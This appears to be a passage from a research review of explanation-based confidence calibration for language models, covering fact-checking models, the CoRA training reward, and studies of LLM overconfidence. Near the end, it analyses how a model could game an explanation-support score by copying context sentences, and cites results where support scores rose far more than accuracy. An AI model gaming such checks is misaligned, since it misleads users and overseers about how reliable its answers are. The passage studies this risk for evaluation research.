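A more basic gap is that Ye and Durrett didn't report expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUC can't replace it, because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. The results therefore support using the calibrator to choose which half of the questions to answer, but they don't show that the confidence numbers are accurate,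 which someone would need to know before setting a fixed confidence threshold for acting on an answer.

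## Limits of the method and what later work shows

### Better checkers of explanations

Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal of whether an explanation is correct, and the "Crestfallen" example supports this. They suggest replacing it with a strong entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, or with a language model that learns the checking task from examples in its prompt.

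Durrett's group later built an entailment checker, described in *MiniCheck* (2024). The model has 770 million parameters and scores how well a document supports a given sentence. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

The training examples target errors that word overlap misses. To make some of them, GPT-3.5 split a claim into simple facts, and for each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document that covered all of these sentences and another that left one out. The second document does not support the claim, but its word overlap with the claim may be almost as high.

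Researchers often compare such checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from the same paper that pools human-labelled claims. They usually measure balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. A larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, averages 77.4%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to reason about each claim. *GauntletScore* (2026), which matches the best published checkers, averages about 79.5%, ranging from 60% on one dataset to 91% on another. Checkers can also fail on unfamiliar material. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the larger MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and ThinknCheck scored 64.7%.

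General-purpose language models can also check whether a source supports a claim. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini, with no examples in its prompt, scored higher than MiniCheck on five of eleven datasets, lower on five and the same on one.

The table uses the ADVHOTPOT counts to estimate roughly what would happen if a system withheld every answer whose explanation a checker rejected. This assumes that the checker correctly judges 78% of factual explanations and 78% of nonfactual ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

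| Checker's accuracy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 48 | 36 | 57% |
| 90% | 48 | 18 | 73% |
| 100% | 48 | 3 | 94% |

All three checkers catch about half of the 95 wrong answers. The less accurate ones miss some nonfactual explanations but offset this by mistakenly rejecting factual explanations that accompany wrong answers. Their main drawback is that they reject more right answers.

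A calibrator should lose less than the table suggests, because it can use a graded score instead of a verdict. MiniCheck produces such a score, which could replace v in Ye and Durrett's formula with no other change. However, *MiniCheck* only evaluates how well the checker recognizes supported claims, so it doesn't show how much the scores would improve calibration.

### A judge's score as a training reward

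In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to be confident only when their explanations support their answers, rather than adjusting the models' confidence afterwards. They don't cite Ye and Durrett, but they also compare a model's confidence with the quality of its explanation.

During training, a second language model acts as a judge and scores each explanation from 0 to 1. Its rubric asks, among other things, whether the explanation uses relevant evidence, whether the steps follow from one another and whether they lead to the chosen answer. The score therefore reflects consistency as well as factuality. The judge may receive background facts but never the correct answer. The reward for each response is

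R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0)

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the model's probability for its answer, and Q is the judge's score. T is high when Q and C are both high and close together. Being right matters most. With C at 0.9, a right answer earns 1.18 if Q is 0.9 and 1.04 if Q is 0.5, while a wrong answer earns −0.18 or −0.22.

Xiong and colleagues applied this to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in mathematics (MathQA), medicine (MedQA) and elementary science (OpenBookQA). For each dataset, they trained on 200 questions and tested on 500 others. They compared the results with those of the original models, fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

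CoRA had the smallest gap between confidence and explanation quality in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, according to a judge not used in training. It had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in five combinations, including all three on MathQA, but did slightly worse than the original model in two others. On MedQA, it had the lowest ECE only with Gemma 2, where ECE fell from 46.9 to 42.2 points, still a very large error.

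In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues predicted whether answers were right from surface features of the reasoning, such as its length, the number of steps, hedging words and the share of digits. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.59 and 0.85 on MathQA and between 0.48 and 0.63 on the other two datasets. In mathematics, at least, the style of an explanation can help identify errors without checking its content.

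### Evidence, labels and answer probabilities

Ye and Durrett's method needs source text to compare with the explanation, some labelled examples from each task, and the model's probability for its answer. Users of a commercial model depend on the provider for both the probability and the explanation. If the provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, a checker can score only that summary.

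When a question comes without source text, a system can search for relevant documents after the model has answered and check the explanation against them. But a true statement will look unsupported if the search misses the right document. Checking can also take a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* gives the example of model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. MiniCheck reduces the number by checking whole sentences instead of individual facts, which its developers found accurate enough.

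The chance that a response is correct can be estimated without the answering model's probabilities. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate this chance for new responses. They trained it on responses from eight language models, with each response labeled right or wrong. On Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-8B's estimates had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 when Llama3-70B judged its own answers.

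The predictor was more accurate when given the full response than when given only the chosen letter, so the text around an answer carries information about whether the answer is right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". Their experiment doesn't show whether the predictor also detects unsupported statements.

This approach needs close to 10,000 labelled training examples for each model, far more than the 32 to 128 that Ye and Durrett used. However, much of what the predictor learned carried over to a new task. After training on MMLU, without any TriviaQA labels, it ranked answers to TriviaQA as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. Its confidence was less accurate, with an ECE of 10.5 points. Recalibration with 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled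 examples, reduced this to 3.1 points.

### Whether 80% confidence means 80% correct

A later study gives reason to doubt confidence numbers from models that explain their answers. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured expected calibration error (ECE), which Ye and Durrett didn't report. They tested Meta's LLaMA models on reasoning questions with prompts that included explanations. On CommonsenseQA, going from no examples to four raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.6% to 64.4%, but also raised its ECE from 4.8 to 28.3 points. They conclude that writing out reasoning makes calibration worse, although the added examples may account for part of the increase.

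The usual remedy, dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, did not fix the problem in the text classification tests. A method called scaling-binning did better. It fits a correction, sorts the corrected confidences into groups of equal size, and replaces each one with its group's average. On one sentiment dataset, this reduced ECE from 9.9 to 1.0 points. Ye and Durrett's formula is more flexible than division by a constant, but it has no grouping step. Adding one could make the confidence numbers more accurate, but would require more labelled examples.

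Zhang and colleagues also read the explanations on CommonsenseQA and found that correct explanations were strongly correlated with correct answers, though they give no figure. This supports the idea behind the method with a different family of models.

Explanations can help calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations in the training data. Explanations lowered accuracy on 11 tasks, but on 12 they reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to calibration. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 50.6 points without explanations and 5.9 with them.

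The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to its answer after writing an explanation. That probability may be close to 1 because the explanation already points to one answer. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten explanations, each with an answer, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one. Those answers can differ even if the model assigns each a probability close to 1 after writing its explanation.

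More recent models are still overconfident on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence as a number. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A single correction for all tasks would therefore make confidence less accurate on some of them, so there is good reason to fit a calibrator on labels from the task at hand.

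Reasoning models were better calibrated than other models on one of the tests, in which models estimated a person's age at death and the chance that their estimate was within a certain number of years of the actual age. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from official US life tables. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.7 points for reasoning models and 15.0 for the others.

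Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, traced some of the overconfidence to whether an answer is presented as the model's own. They showed six models the same answers, either as the model's own or as the user's, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. A model that checks its own explanations might be too lenient for the same reason. If so, presenting the explanation as someone else's could help, as it did for answers.

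### Well-supported explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can be factual but omit relevant evidence. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict grammatical and sound features of languages from data about related and nearby languages. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether the language Anuta has a certain kind of gender system. It correctly answered no, explaining that most related and nearby languages lack the feature and that Anuta's closest relative in the data lacks it too. Both statements were true, but the explanation omitted evidence for the opposite answer, which was that the geographically nearest language in the data has the feature.

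A factuality check would pass this explanation without showing whether it is faithful. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their judge's score.

Explanations can be useful for calibration even if they don't reflect how a model reaches its answers, as long as bad explanations keep accompanying wrong answers. But training such a model could improve its explanations without improving its answers. Ye and Durrett's score would be especially easy to exploit, because a model could get a perfect score by copying sentences from the context, whatever answer it gave.

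CoRA provides some evidence, because it rewards models for explanations that score well. In the clearest case, Gemma 2 on MedQA, the average support score rose from 81.5 to 94.5 out of 100, while accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 55.6%. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy almost as much, to 54.6%, but raised the support score only to 82.6.

These averages limit how far apart the average scores of right and wrong answers can be. After training, 44.4% of answers were wrong. Even if every right answer had scored 100, the wrong ones would have needed to average at least 88 to bring the overall average to 94.5. The same calculation for the original model gives a minimum of 62. The largest possible gap between the two averages therefore fell from 38 points to 12.

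A small difference can still rank answers well if it is consistent, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how well the support score separated right from wrong answers before or after training. This increase in support was also the largest among their nine combinations. Still, it shows that a model can learn to write much better-supported explanations while getting nearly as many answers wrong as before. The reward slightly reinforces this, because a wrong answer loses fewer points when its explanation scores higher.

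### Contradictions in a newer model

Later models could differ from InstructGPT in how often their explanations are wrong and how well those errors predict wrong answers. Wang and colleagues provide evidence on both points. Five annotators judged whether Llama-3.1-70B's explanations for 180 predictions contradicted the data in the prompt or the model's own answer. On average, they found contradictions in 20.9% of the explanations, though their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.415).

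Contradictions in the explanations were a poor guide to wrong answers. At least three of the five annotators found a contradiction in 30 of the explanations, but 26 of the 30 answers were right. In a random sample of 30 explanations that no annotator had flagged, 29 answers were right. The flagged explanations came with more wrong answers, as expected, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

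In Ye and Durrett's ADVHOTPOT results, by contrast, 94% of the answers with nonfactual explanations were wrong. Part of the difference arises because Llama made few errors overall, about 13 in 180 answers. But Llama also gave flawed explanations with right answers much more often, about 16% of the time compared with 2% for InstructGPT. The studies used different tasks and criteria, so the newer model may not be the reason for the difference.

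The four errors among the flagged cases also had little to do with invented facts. In all four, the whole explanation was "Insufficient direct evidence", which was also the explanation in four flagged cases where the answer was right. The remaining 22 flagged cases all had right answers.

Llama's stated confidence identified wrong answers better than the flagged explanations did. Llama gave low confidence for 28 of the 180 answers, and 10 of those were wrong, compared with 3 of the other 152. Withholding the low-confidence answers would have avoided 10 of the 13 errors and lost 18 right answers. Withholding the 30 answers with flagged explanations would have avoided 4 errors and lost 26 right answers. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 on the prediction task, but the annotators judged only Llama's explanations.
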